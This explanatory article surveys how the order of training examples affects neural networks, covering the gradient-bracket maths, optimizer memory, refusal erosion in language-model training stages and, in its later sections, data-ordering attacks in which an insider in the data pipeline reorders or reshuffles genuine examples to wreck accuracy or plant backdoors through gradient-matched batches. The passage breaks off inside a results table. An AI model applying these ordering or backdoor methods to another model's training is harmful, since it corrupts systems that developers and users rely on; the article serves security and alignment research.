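# Training Example Order as an Attack Surface and a Lever for Alignment

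## What does it mean to change only the order of training?

Training order is the sequence in which a neural network receives its examples. Engineers usually shuffle the examples at random and otherwise ignore their order, yet two runs on identical examples in different orders can produce different models. Security researchers care because someone who controls only the order might damage a model, or plant a behaviour in it, using only genuine examples. Order also matters for alignment (the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend), since developers put safety training at particular points in a long process and later training can weaken its effects. It is hard to tell from the literature how much order matters, partly because quite a few experiments on "order" or "timing" also change which data the model trains on, or how often.

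### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them. To train a network, engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is wrong and low when it is right. For a network that labels photographs, the loss on one photograph is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, and each entry is a slope that measures how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving every parameter a little against its slope lowers the loss.

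The exact gradient averages over the whole training set, which costs too much to compute at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with a batch, a small group of examples, and updates the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_k(\theta_k)$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss on batch $k$ and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* works out the saving for an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs. Ninety epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) in batches of 256 take 450,000 updates, and the same number of updates on the full set would need 5,000 times as much computation. Most practical training uses refinements of this rule, but the batch-by-batch structure is the same.

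Training data is shuffled because each batch is only a sample of the dataset. The gradient of a randomly chosen batch equals the full gradient on average, although any single batch's gradient can be far from it. Data loaders, the software that feeds examples to the network, therefore permute the dataset at the start of each epoch and cut it into batches that don't overlap, so each example appears exactly once per epoch. The SGD update rule doesn't enforce this shuffling. It computes each gradient at $\theta_k$, the parameters left by the earlier batches, and the same arithmetic applies if someone has sorted the list.

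Large language models are typically trained in a single pass over their pretraining text. The examples therefore appear in only one order, and there is no later epoch in which a new shuffle could even out the effects of an unlucky one.

### The stages of a language model

Developers also train language models in stages, which gives the training data a coarse order that shuffling doesn't change. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering. A third stage uses another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle.

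Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example requests paired with good replies. Preference training then uses pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply preferred over the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, and a coefficient in its loss controls how far the model can drift from its SFT version. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, and those that receive higher rewards become more likely. The reward might be based on whether a mathematical answer is right.

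Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, call the last stretch of pretraining data before instruction tuning the "final window". In their main experiments it is 500 million tokens, about 1% of what came before. They then measure "refusal erosion", which is the share of harmful requests the model refuses after SFT minus the share it refuses after DPO or RL. A positive value means the later stage removed some refusals, even if it had nothing to do with safety.

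The stages differ greatly in how strongly each example affects the parameters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with learning rates of 0.0004 in pretraining, 0.00004 in SFT and 0.000001 in RL, a 400-fold range. The recipe in *WildTrace* (2026) for an Olmo 3 model has two epochs of SFT at a learning rate of 0.00008 and one epoch of DPO at 0.000001.

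### Four interventions on eight examples

Suppose a training set holds eight requests to a chatbot, each labelled with the right response. A1 to A4 are harmless and labelled "answer", and R1 to R4 are harmful and labelled "refuse". With batches of two, one epoch of SFT takes four updates.

| Intervention | What the model trains on | What differs from the ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| None | A1 R3, R1 A4, A2 R2, R4 A3 | |
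| Order-only change | A1 A4, A2 A3, R3 R1, R2 R4 | The sequence: all refusals now come last |
| Replacement | R1 R1, R2 R3, A1 R1, R4 R2 | R1 appears three times and R2 twice; A2, A3 and A4 never appear |
| Moving a source to another stage | R1 R2, R3 R4 in pretraining, then A1 A4, A2 A3 in SFT | The sequence, plus the learning rate and surrounding data for R1 to R4 |
| Adding or altering data | A1 R3, R1 A4, A2 R2, R4 A3, with R1 labelled "answer" | The content of the dataset |

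Only the order-only change meets the strict definition, because the model still sees all eight examples, unaltered, once each. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) holds experiments to the same condition and contrasts it with curriculum learning, which in LeDoux's usage also selects which examples the model gets. Many people use "curriculum" more loosely, for any deliberate schedule, such as easy examples first. A curriculum in this looser sense is order-only if it sorts every full epoch by difficulty, but not if it starts with the easy half of the data and widens from there, because the easy half then gets extra exposure.

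*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of order-only change. Batch reordering keeps each batch intact but changes the sequence of batches, while batch reshuffling regroups the examples into different batches, as in the table. Permuting examples within a batch does essentially nothing, since the update averages over the batch. The paper also covers replacement, which the backdoors it reports depend on.

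Replacement leaves every example genuine and correctly labelled, so inspecting examples one at a time turns up nothing wrong. But in the table, the share of refusals has risen from half to seven-eighths, and a model trained on that sequence may refuse too much simply because it saw more refusals. Counting how often each example appears would reveal replacement, but not a change in order alone.

Moving a whole source to another training stage changes more than order, even if each example still appears once with its label intact. With the learning rates in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, the model would train on R1 to R4 with steps ten times larger than before, amid far more unrelated text. If the final model refuses less, order is only one of several possible explanations.

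Lu and colleagues test the effect of order separately from the effect of data. Their main comparison trains copies of one model on different final windows (web text, safety text, mathematical text and so on), so the data differ between copies. In the order test, one copy trains on a window's worth of filtered web text and then a window's worth of safety text, while another trains on the same two windows in the opposite order. Both copies get the same text within the same stage, so a difference between them has to come from the order.

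In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduce safety data, such as rewritten versions of harmful web pages and examples of refusals, after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token pretraining run. The later they start, the less of this data the model gets, so timing and amount change together. The experiment makes sense for a developer who has to choose a starting point, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

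In ordinary data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples; the flipped label on R1 is about the smallest case. A result about one of these four interventions may not hold for another, so the discussion of each study below specifies which one it tested.

### Where the strict definition gets blurry

Rerunning a pipeline with a different random seed is often not quite a pure change of order. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents a midtraining run of OLMo 2 1B in which the loader permutes the chunks of text once, from seed 42, and the run uses only the first 97.1% of the permuted list. Another seed would leave out a different 2.9%, so it would also replace a small part of the data. In the same run, the learning rate reaches zero slightly early and stays there for the last 11 of 23,852 updates, so the text in those updates counts as used but can't change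 the parameters. More generally, when the learning rate changes during a stage, an example's position affects the size of its step, which is one way a strict order-only change can have an effect.

The definition fits RL even less well. A developer can reorder the prompts, but the model writes the replies, and its replies change during training. In GRPO, a widely used RL method, a reply's reward counts only relative to the other replies to the same prompt. If all of them score the same, the prompt gives no reward signal at that step, though it might have given one a thousand steps earlier. The *WildTrace* experiments sample eight replies per prompt and record which prompts had replies with different scores. So "the same data in another order" has a precise meaning for pretraining, SFT and DPO on fixed datasets, but only a rough one for RL.

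### Who can set the order

Many people and programs can affect the order of training examples. Shumailov and colleagues point out that malicious code could sit in the operating system that handles file requests, in the disk, in a distributed storage manager, in the sampling software, or in the prefetch step that queues data ahead of time. For a large model, different parties may control these components. The researchers add that people rarely test or enforce the randomness that SGD assumes.

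The data loader is the layer above storage. In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, an object called a sampler produces the sequence of examples, and users can supply their own. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.utils.data*, shuffling is off by default, and for datasets that arrive as a stream, the user's code entirely determines the order. Even without an attacker, a user who forgets to turn on shuffling can end up training a model on a sorted file in sorted order.

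When the loader shuffles, a random seed determines the order, so whoever picks the seed picks the order. A seed chosen for its effects looks no more suspicious than any other. Someone could in principle try many seeds and keep the one whose order happens to have the most useful effects, although each try requires a training run or a decent approximation of one.

Curriculum designers work openly and on a larger scale, so a bad decision by them would displace far more text than a bad random seed. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, concentrates mathematics, code and instruction-following material in the later stages of base training to prepare the model for post-training.

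Fine-tuning customers can control both the content and the order of the training data. On Thinking Machines' *Tinker* service, for example, the customer writes the training loop and sends the data for each update, while the company runs the computation. For such a customer, control over the order adds much only if the provider screens examples individually and ignores their sequence.

Finally, another model may set the order. LeDoux singles out one model's influence on another's training as a safety concern, because an audit of individual examples can't reveal a pattern in their sequence. A model that only ranks or schedules existing data controls order and, depending on the set-up, exposure, while a model that generates the data also controls content.

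### The vocabulary of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines standard terms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An integrity attack makes a system fail at its intended task and produce outputs that suit the attacker. An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and reliable use of the system. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a grey-box attacker falls in between.

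Researchers use the terms for attacks differently, and the differences matter for ordering attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call a general loss of accuracy from poisoning an availability attack. Shumailov and colleagues call it an integrity attack, and keep "availability" for slowing training down or undoing its progress. Their black-box attacker is also unusual, because it can't see the target model and knows nothing about the data in advance, but sits inside the data pipeline, sees every batch and trains a stand-in model on them. It has far more access than the attacker in NIST's black-box case, an outsider who can at most query the model.

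Control of order doesn't fit neatly into NIST's list of attacker capabilities for predictive systems either. NIST uses "training data control" to mean inserting or modifying examples, which an order-only attacker never does. The nearest entry is probably "source code control", which includes tampering with the random number generator.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An image classifier might work normally until a picture contains a certain patch, and then output the label the attacker wanted. This makes backdoors harder to notice than general damage, which usually shows up in routine accuracy tests.

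The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. Shumailov and colleagues call it trigger accuracy. It should be compared with a baseline, because a model with no backdoor will also give some inputs the target label. Their clean models did so for about 10% of test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on clean inputs should be reported too, because an attack that wrecks the model is unlikely to stay hidden. Safety researchers also use "attack success rate" to mean how often a model goes along with harmful requests. Sam and colleagues use it this way, and the attacker in their experiment is whoever types the request, since nobody has tampered with the training.

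## Why does order change what a network learns?

Order matters because a batch's gradient depends on the network's current parameters, which earlier updates have changed. If each batch always produced the same gradient, the updates would add up to the same total in any order. How much a batch's gradient changes as the parameters move depends on the curvature of the loss, and two updates are enough to show the effect.

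### Two updates in two orders

A network with parameters $\theta_0$ is about to train on two batches, A and B. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the loss on A and on B at $\theta_0$. The Hessian $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss at $\theta_0$. It measures curvature, so moving the parameters by a small vector $d$ changes the gradient on B by about $H_B d$. $H_A$ is the same matrix for A, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

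Suppose A comes first. The first update moves the parameters by $-\eta g_A$, which changes the gradient on B from $g_B$ to about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. The second update is $-\eta$ times that new gradient. Adding the two updates, and doing the same for the opposite order, gives

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A + O(\eta^3)$$

$$\theta_{BA} = \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A g_B + O(\eta^3)$$

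where $O(\eta^3)$ stands for leftover terms that shrink at least as fast as $\eta^3$ when the learning rate falls. The parts proportional to $\eta$ are identical, so they cancel:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

The vector in parentheses is the Lie bracket of the two batches' (negative) gradient fields, or "the bracket" for short. $H_B g_A$ describes how a step on A alters the next step on B, and $H_A g_B$ describes the reverse. Order matters to the extent that these two effects differ. A and B can also be whole data sources, such as code and news, with one step on each.

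The bracket is zero if A and B are the same batch. It is also zero if neither loss has any curvature near $\theta_0$, or if the two losses depend on separate parameters, because then a step on one can't change the gradient of the other. Two bowl-shaped losses with the same minimum and the same axes also give zero. But if the two batches only have equal gradients, $g_A = g_B = g$, the bracket is $(H_B - H_A)g$, which is usually not zero. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) point out in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* that a zero bracket removes only the leading term, so smaller order effects can survive.

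The formula is accurate for real networks when the steps are small. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested it on seven language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They took one step on each of two tasks, in both orders, and compared the measured gap between the two results with the gap they had calculated from the same batches using the formula. The median ratio was 1.002.

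The learning rate at which the gap between the two orders reaches 10% of the total movement ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.05 across models and task pairs. Within a single model, sensitivity to order varied up to 15-fold between task pairs. So there doesn't seem to be a general learning rate below which order stops mattering. On three smaller models, training all the parameters made the network more sensitive to order than LoRA did, typically by a factor of four and in one case by a factor of 60.

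### An example with one parameter

Let the loss on A be $\tfrac12\theta^2$, with its minimum at 0, and the loss on B be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, with its minimum at 1. The gradients are $\theta$ and $\theta - 1$, and both second derivatives are 1, so the bracket is $\theta - (\theta - 1) = 1$ everywhere. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted gap is $0.1^2 \times 1 = 0.01$.

If $\theta$ starts at 0, a step on A leaves it there, and a step on B then moves it to 0.1. In the other order, the step on B moves $\theta$ to 0.1 and the step on A brings it back to 0.09. The gap is exactly 0.01, with no leftover terms because the curvature is constant. In each order, $\theta$ ends closer to the later source than it does in the other order.

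Longer runs make the gap much bigger. Each schedule below has twenty steps on A and twenty on B, and the average of the two losses is lowest at 0.5.

| Schedule | Final value of $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| 20 steps of A, then 20 of B | 0.88 |
| 20 steps of B, then 20 of A | 0.11 |
| 20 alternating pairs, A then B | 0.52 |
| 20 alternating pairs, B then A | 0.47 |
| Random shuffles | 0.49 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09 |

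The two block schedules show recency, the tendency of later data to have more influence. Each step moves $\theta$ a tenth of the way to the current source's minimum, which also shrinks the effect of every earlier step by a tenth. The last of the forty steps therefore has about 61 times as much influence as the first.

Mixing the two sources weakens the recency effect because each source then has both early and late steps. Turning the first schedule into the second takes 400 swaps of neighbouring A and B steps. Each swap changes the final value by 0.01, and every later step shrinks that change by a tenth. The changes add up to the gap of 0.77. If the schedules instead alternate between A and B, reversing every pair takes only 20 swaps, so the gap is about 0.05.

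A real network has far more parameters, and two sources may share only some of them, so training on B need not undo what the network learned from A as completely. The curvature of its loss also changes during training. It is therefore unclear how well a bracket calculated for two steps predicts the effect of order over several hundred.

Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested this on small image classifiers, training each on one two-class task and then on another with plain SGD. The damage to the first task almost exactly matched the difference in its loss between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 means that both measures put the runs in the same order. Kwapong notes that this match is nearly guaranteed by construction, since a task trained last ends near its own optimum. More informatively, the size of the bracket, averaged over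 the first 20 of roughly 400 steps on the second task, ranked the runs by this difference in loss fairly well, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.83.

That held only when the network had learned the first task properly. A weaker network with about 78% accuracy gave correlations of 0.03 and 0.29 in two versions of the experiment. Kwapong attributes the failure to the gradient that remains when the first task is only half-learned. With that gradient present, steps on the second task can raise the first task's loss directly, even without curvature.

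### Why shuffling makes most of the effect cancel

Under a fresh random shuffle, either of two batches may come first, and the resulting $\eta^2$ terms point in unrelated directions. LeDoux compares their sum to a random walk, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ steps. If the order is consistent, the terms can keep pointing the same way, and their sum can grow in proportion to $n$. If the terms are of equal size, then after 10,000 steps the sum is about 100 times the size of one term in the first case and 10,000 times in the second. The part of the gradient that doesn't depend on order points fairly steadily towards lower loss, and under shuffling it eventually outweighs the accumulated order effects.

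Shuffling cancels the effects of order only on average, and what remains is one source of the variation between runs with different seeds. If the data is shuffled only once, every epoch repeats the same sequence of batches, and their effects can add up. LeDoux uses this to explain a modular-arithmetic experiment in which reusing one random order gave a very different result from reshuffling every epoch.

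**Learning rate.** The effect of swapping two examples scales with the square of the learning rate. In the example, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the gap between the two block schedules from 0.77 to 0.03, but mostly because forty such small steps hardly train the parameter. With ten times as many steps, the gap returns to 0.75, while the spread between random shuffles falls from 0.09 to 0.03. Slower, longer training therefore helps random order effects average out but hardly reduces the effect of a consistent order.

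**Curvature.** Doubling both losses in the example also doubles their gradients and second derivatives, which makes the bracket four times as large. In a network with many parameters, the gradient's direction matters too. LeDoux notes that $H_B g_A$ is largest when the gradient on A lies along the directions in which B's loss curves most. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that the bracket overlaps with the ten directions of strongest curvature at least hundreds of times more than chance would predict, though these directions often account for only a few per cent of the bracket.

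**Batch size.** Larger batches are more alike if the loader draws them at random. The random part of a batch's gradient shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, and the bracket between two random batches shrinks with it. In the example, if every batch is half A and half B, the batches are identical, each with its minimum at 0.5, and reordering them does nothing. But if the loader reads a file sorted by source, a larger batch averages over more examples of the same kind, and the difference between sources remains.

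### Why optimizers with memory are more sensitive to order

The explanation so far assumes plain SGD, which has no memory apart from the parameters. Most language models are trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and another of their squares. It steps along the first average and divides each parameter's step by the square root of the second, so that parameters with small gradients still move. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that resetting such stored state can change what a network does later, even if its weights and data stay the same.

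Momentum alone is enough to change the two-step result. In a common form, the optimizer updates an average $m$ and then moves the parameters along it:

$$m_k = \beta m_{k-1} + (1-\beta) g_k, \qquad \theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \eta\, m_k$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the first gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first step and 0.09 in the second, for a total of 0.19. The second gradient has a weight of only 0.1. Swapping A and B therefore changes the endpoint by

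$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx -0.09\,\eta\,(g_A - g_B)$$

With momentum, the parts proportional to $\eta$ no longer cancel, so orders can produce different results even without curvature. This gap is first order in the learning rate, while the gap under plain SGD is second order, which makes the momentum gap much larger when learning rates are small. In the one-parameter example with a rate of 0.1, the gaps are about the same size, 0.009 with momentum and 0.01 without it. With a rate of 0.001, the gap with momentum is 90 times larger.

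Momentum also reverses the direction of the effect in the example. A then B ends at 0.010 and B then A ends at 0.019, so the source that came first has more influence, because a later gradient has had less time to take effect. Over longer stretches, the later source has more influence again, since a $\beta$ of 0.9 gives the average a memory of only about ten steps. Twenty steps of A followed by twenty of B still end near 0.88 with momentum, and the reverse order ends near 0.26.

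*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if an optimizer's memory lasts a fixed number of steps whatever the learning rate, reordering the same batches generally has a first-order effect. AdamW meets this condition. Over 16 steps of AdamW with common settings, the weight on a gradient falls from 0.815 in the first position to 0.100 in the last.

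Sweeney then measured how the gap between two orders changes with the learning rate in LoRA fine-tuning. On Pythia-1B, the gap grew as the learning rate to the power 1.988 with plain SGD and 0.998 with momentum, very close to the predicted 2 and 1. The exponent for AdamW was also near 1. When Sweeney lengthened the memory as the learning rate fell, so that it always covered about the same amount of movement, the exponent for momentum rose to 1.960. This is good evidence that the fixed memory causes the lower exponent.

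Part of the first-order gap is only a delay, because the rest of a late gradient is still stored in the average and later steps will apply it. This suggests that the effect matters most at the end of a run, or at the end of a stage if the next one starts with a fresh optimizer. Shuffling also helps. Sweeney calculates that the gaps from $N$ independently shuffled stretches add up in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, while those from consistently ordered stretches can add up in proportion to $N$.

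Experiments on image classifiers support the idea that the optimizer's memory contributes to order effects. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, trained networks for a few steps on batch A and a few on batch B, in both orders, and compared their predictions. The difference grew with the number of steps, typically more slowly if they reset the optimizer between A and B. In their main test, they trained two copies of a network on slightly different versions of A and then on the same B. Training on B significantly widened the difference between the copies in 35 of 50 set-ups with the optimizer's memory intact, but in only 22 of 50 after a reset. These runs covered at most six steps per batch, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how much it matters over a full training run.

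### Can the bracket predict the better order?

If the bracket causes most of the order effect under plain SGD, a developer should be able to calculate which of two orders is better without training in either. Suppose the aim is a low loss on some target data E, with gradient $g_E$. For small steps,

$$L_E(\theta_{AB}) - L_E(\theta_{BA}) \approx \eta^2\; g_E \cdot (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

A negative result means that A should come first. In the one-parameter example with B as the target, $g_E$ is −1 and the bracket is 1, so the formula correctly puts A first and B last. The calculation requires only the products $H_B g_A$ and $H_A g_B$, each of which takes about as much compute as two gradients. It doesn't require a full Hessian, which would be impossibly large for a language model.

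Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, tested the method on four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The data came from 17 parts of a large text collection called the Pile. These parts included GitHub code, medical abstracts and the Enron emails. Each part served as the target for 12 random pairs of sources, and Sweeney ran each of the 204 resulting cases with five seeds. In each case, Sweeney predicted the better order, then trained in both orders, taking one SGD step on each source with the same batches, and compared the losses on held-out target text. Training updated only two matrices in the final layer, about 1–2% of the parameters.

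The prediction was right in 82% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler rule that takes less compute is to put last the source whose gradient is more similar to the target's. It was right in 61% to 78% of cases, so the curvature adds information. Accuracy was higher in post-training, at 98.1% for SFT and 98.9% for DPO, both on one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

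All these figures are for a single step per source. To see how long a prediction stays useful, Sweeney computed it once at the start for Llama-3.2-1B and then trained for longer, with 1,020 trials at each length.

| Steps per source | Correct with plain SGD | Correct with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | not reported |
| 5 | 94.3% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 46.7% |

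With SGD, the prediction works well for 10 or 20 steps but is only modestly better than guessing after 50. Accuracy drops to 73% for SFT and 72% for DPO after 20 steps. With AdamW, the prediction is close to useless throughout, which fits the analysis of optimizer memory because the method predicts a second-order effect and AdamW adds a first-order one. A variant that accounts for Adam's stored averages reached 59.6% accuracy after 10 steps. Most developers use AdamW and train for thousands of steps, so the method doesn't yet solve their ordering problem.

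The effects it predicts are also tiny. On Llama-3.2-1B with a learning rate of 0.001, the two orders gave target losses that differed by about 0.0003 on average after one step on each source. Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.003, made the average difference about 165 times larger, roughly in line with the hundredfold increase expected from $\eta^2$ scaling.

The method extends to more than two sources. With three sources, Sweeney's pairwise scores identified the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of 200 trials. With 85 programming languages as sources and Python as the target, the predicted order did better than about 99% of 500 random orders, again with one step per source.

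Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko ran a harder test, in which they computed the bracket from one sample of data, trained on a second and measured the effects on a third. The prediction failed. They compared the predicted and actual gaps between the two orders by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.04, against 0.9987 when they used the same sample for the bracket and the training steps. For the effects on loss, predicting no difference would have been more accurate. Most of the planned cases fell outside the step sizes they had fixed in advance, so the overall test was invalid by their own rules, but there was no sign that the prediction worked in the cases that did qualify.

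Sweeney's accuracy figures may therefore depend on having the actual training batches. A developer who plans a curriculum months ahead won't have those batches, but an attacker inside the data pipeline, like the one Shumailov and colleagues describe, might have them.

Some evidence suggests that parts of the bracket carry over between samples. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) found that brackets from separate batches mostly agreed on the 20 output tokens that the order would affect most, with far more overlap than random directions gave. The weights also keep a trace of the order. After one step per source, the trace was clear enough to tell which of two models had which order in 92% of cases, but it fades as training continues.

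## Can reordering clean data break or backdoor a model?

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues reported that an attacker who controls only how genuine examples reach a network can wreck its accuracy, set back its training by manipulating a single epoch, or plant a backdoor. The evidence for general damage is fairly good for small image classifiers, although most of the damage seems to come from regrouping examples into new batches rather than from the order of the batches. The backdoors are less reliable and depend on repeating some examples and dropping others.

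### What the attacker does

During the first epoch, the attacker's code passes every batch along unchanged, keeps a copy, and trains a small stand-in network, the surrogate, on the same data. (A white-box attacker can compute the target's loss directly and doesn't need a surrogate.) From the second epoch on, the code discards the real loader's batches, ranks the stored data by its loss on the surrogate, and feeds it to the target in an order based on that ranking.

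The surrogate can be much weaker than the target. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used LeNet-5, a tiny design from the 1990s, as the surrogate for a far larger ResNet-18. The black-box attacks still did about as much damage as the white-box ones.

Ideally, the attacker would compute the order-dependent $\eta^2$ term for many possible orders and pick the most damaging one. That takes too much computation, so Shumailov and colleagues rank by loss instead, reasoning that examples with large losses usually have large gradients. They tried four orderings, shown here for eight items ranked from 1 (lowest loss) to 8 (highest).

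| Ordering | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| High to low | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 8 1 7 2 6 3 5 4 |
| Oscillating outward | 5 4 6 3 7 2 8 1 |

Batch reordering arranges whole batches by loss, while batch reshuffling arranges individual examples, so that examples with similar losses end up in the same batch. If the network currently labels too many photographs "cat", real cats have low losses and are grouped together. The gradient of a batch full of cats is far from the gradient over the full dataset.

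A derivation in the appendix of Shumailov and colleagues also suggests that reshuffling should do more harm. For a single parameter, small steps and normally distributed batch gradients, the high-to-low order is guaranteed to increase the expected order-dependent term if

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m} - 1\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the batch gradients, and $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest curvature. If the curvature varies by up to 10%, $\sigma$ has to be at least 0.18 times $\mu$. Random batches of 32 average out most of the differences between examples, which makes $\sigma$ about 5.7 times smaller than it is for single examples. If the attacker sorts the examples before cutting them into batches, much more of that spread survives.

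The effect occurs even without a neural network. The researchers fitted a straight line to points scattered around $y = 2x + 17$, using one point per update and sorting the points by error. The slope and intercept kept oscillating around the right values, and a step size ten times larger made the oscillation much worse. The line converged when they used batches of four and reordered the batches without changing their contents.

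### How much damage it did

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and AG News (news articles sorted by topic). The ranges below cover the four orderings.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples reshuffled | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

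The figures for reshuffling on CIFAR-10 understate the damage because Shumailov and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which for reshuffling came from the first epoch, before the attack started. In almost all later epochs, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. On AG News, by contrast, reordering whole batches made no real difference, and some orders produced scores slightly above the baseline.

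The loss of 11 or 12 points from batch reordering on CIFAR-10 may not be due to order alone. Image classifiers often train on randomly cropped and rotated copies of the images, with new copies every epoch, which makes memorization harder. An attacker who replays stored batches also replays the same crops and rotations. The attacked networks classified over 99% of their training images correctly, compared with 95.5% without the attack, as one would expect if they had memorized a fixed set of images.

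In additional results, Shumailov and colleagues let the attacker resample the data each epoch. Batch reordering then lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most about 1.6 points. In their appendix, they attribute the effect of resampling to changes in the batches' contents between epochs and to the software recalculating the random crops and rotations. The comparison doesn't separate these two changes. But the order of the batches probably accounts for only a small part of the original drop in accuracy, and some of the remaining 1.6 points may be ordinary variation, since each figure comes from a single run. An attack that freezes the crops and rotations isn't strictly order-only, because an ordinary run would have trained on different versions of the images.

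The evidence that reshuffling does damage is stronger, since three of the four orderings did so consistently across the image and text tasks in the extended results. Batch normalization may contribute to the damage on images, because ResNets rescale their internal signals using each batch's averages, and a batch of similar pictures distorts those averages.

The researchers also attacked only epoch 10 of 100, leaving the rest in random order. Sorting that one epoch from low to high loss still left accuracy about 3 points lower at epoch 100. The most damaging order put a single class in each batch, which doesn't require a surrogate model. Training on a file sorted by label, with shuffling off, would have much the same effect.

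The CIFAR-10 network was probably unusually vulnerable because of its learning rate. It trained with Adam at 0.1, a hundred times the usual default, and order effects grow with the learning rate. In tests of other settings, Shumailov and colleagues found that the attacks work well if the learning rate is high enough and the surrogate learns without converging straight away. However, the CIFAR-100 network used SGD at 0.1, a fairly normal rate, so the damage isn't confined to extreme learning rates.

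### How genuine examples can imitate poisoned ones

An ordinary backdoor attack adds training images that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. These images affect the network only through their average gradient, so a batch of genuine images with the same average gradient would change the parameters in the same way. For example, if a poisoned batch for a two-parameter network has an average gradient of (1.5, 0.5), two genuine images with gradients (1, 2) and (2, −1) have the same average, even if they look nothing like the poisoned images.

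The attacker therefore prepares a poisoned batch $\hat{X}$ but never feeds it to the target. Instead, the attacker looks for a genuine batch $X$ that makes

$$\left\|\nabla L(\hat{X}, \theta_k) - \nabla L(X, \theta_k)\right\|^2$$

as small as possible at the current parameters $\theta_k$. Shumailov and colleagues simply drew 300 random batches and used the closest match. They also filled up to 30% of each attack batch with ordinary examples so that normal learning could continue. Ten attack batches require about 3,000 gradient calculations, roughly as many as two ordinary epochs of CIFAR-10 with batches of 32.

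In theory, an attacker who draws enough batches can get arbitrarily close to any target gradient, provided that the genuine gradients vary in every direction of the parameter space. That is unlikely in a real network. The gradients of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images span at most 50,000 directions, while VGG16, the image network in the backdoor experiments, has more than ten million parameters. In practice, the match was rough. For one trigger, the error shrank noticeably over the first hundred draws and then levelled off, with most of it remaining. But a rough match can be enough if it pushes the parameters in a useful direction for several batches in a row.

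Changing the label a network gave one particular image was fairly easy. After ten ordinary epochs, it took about three to five attack batches on ResNet-18 and VGG-11, ten on MobileNet and around 50 on VGG-16. No network lost more than 10% of its accuracy.

A backdoor is harder to plant because it has to work on any image that carries the trigger. Shumailov and colleagues trained VGG16 normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and then trained it on ten attack batches. They tested two triggers, a flag-like pattern across the whole image and nine white lines at the top, each affecting about 30% of the image. The table gives trigger accuracy, with standard deviations across target classes.

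| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine data, random order | 11 ± 2% | 10 ± 1% | 10 ± 2% |
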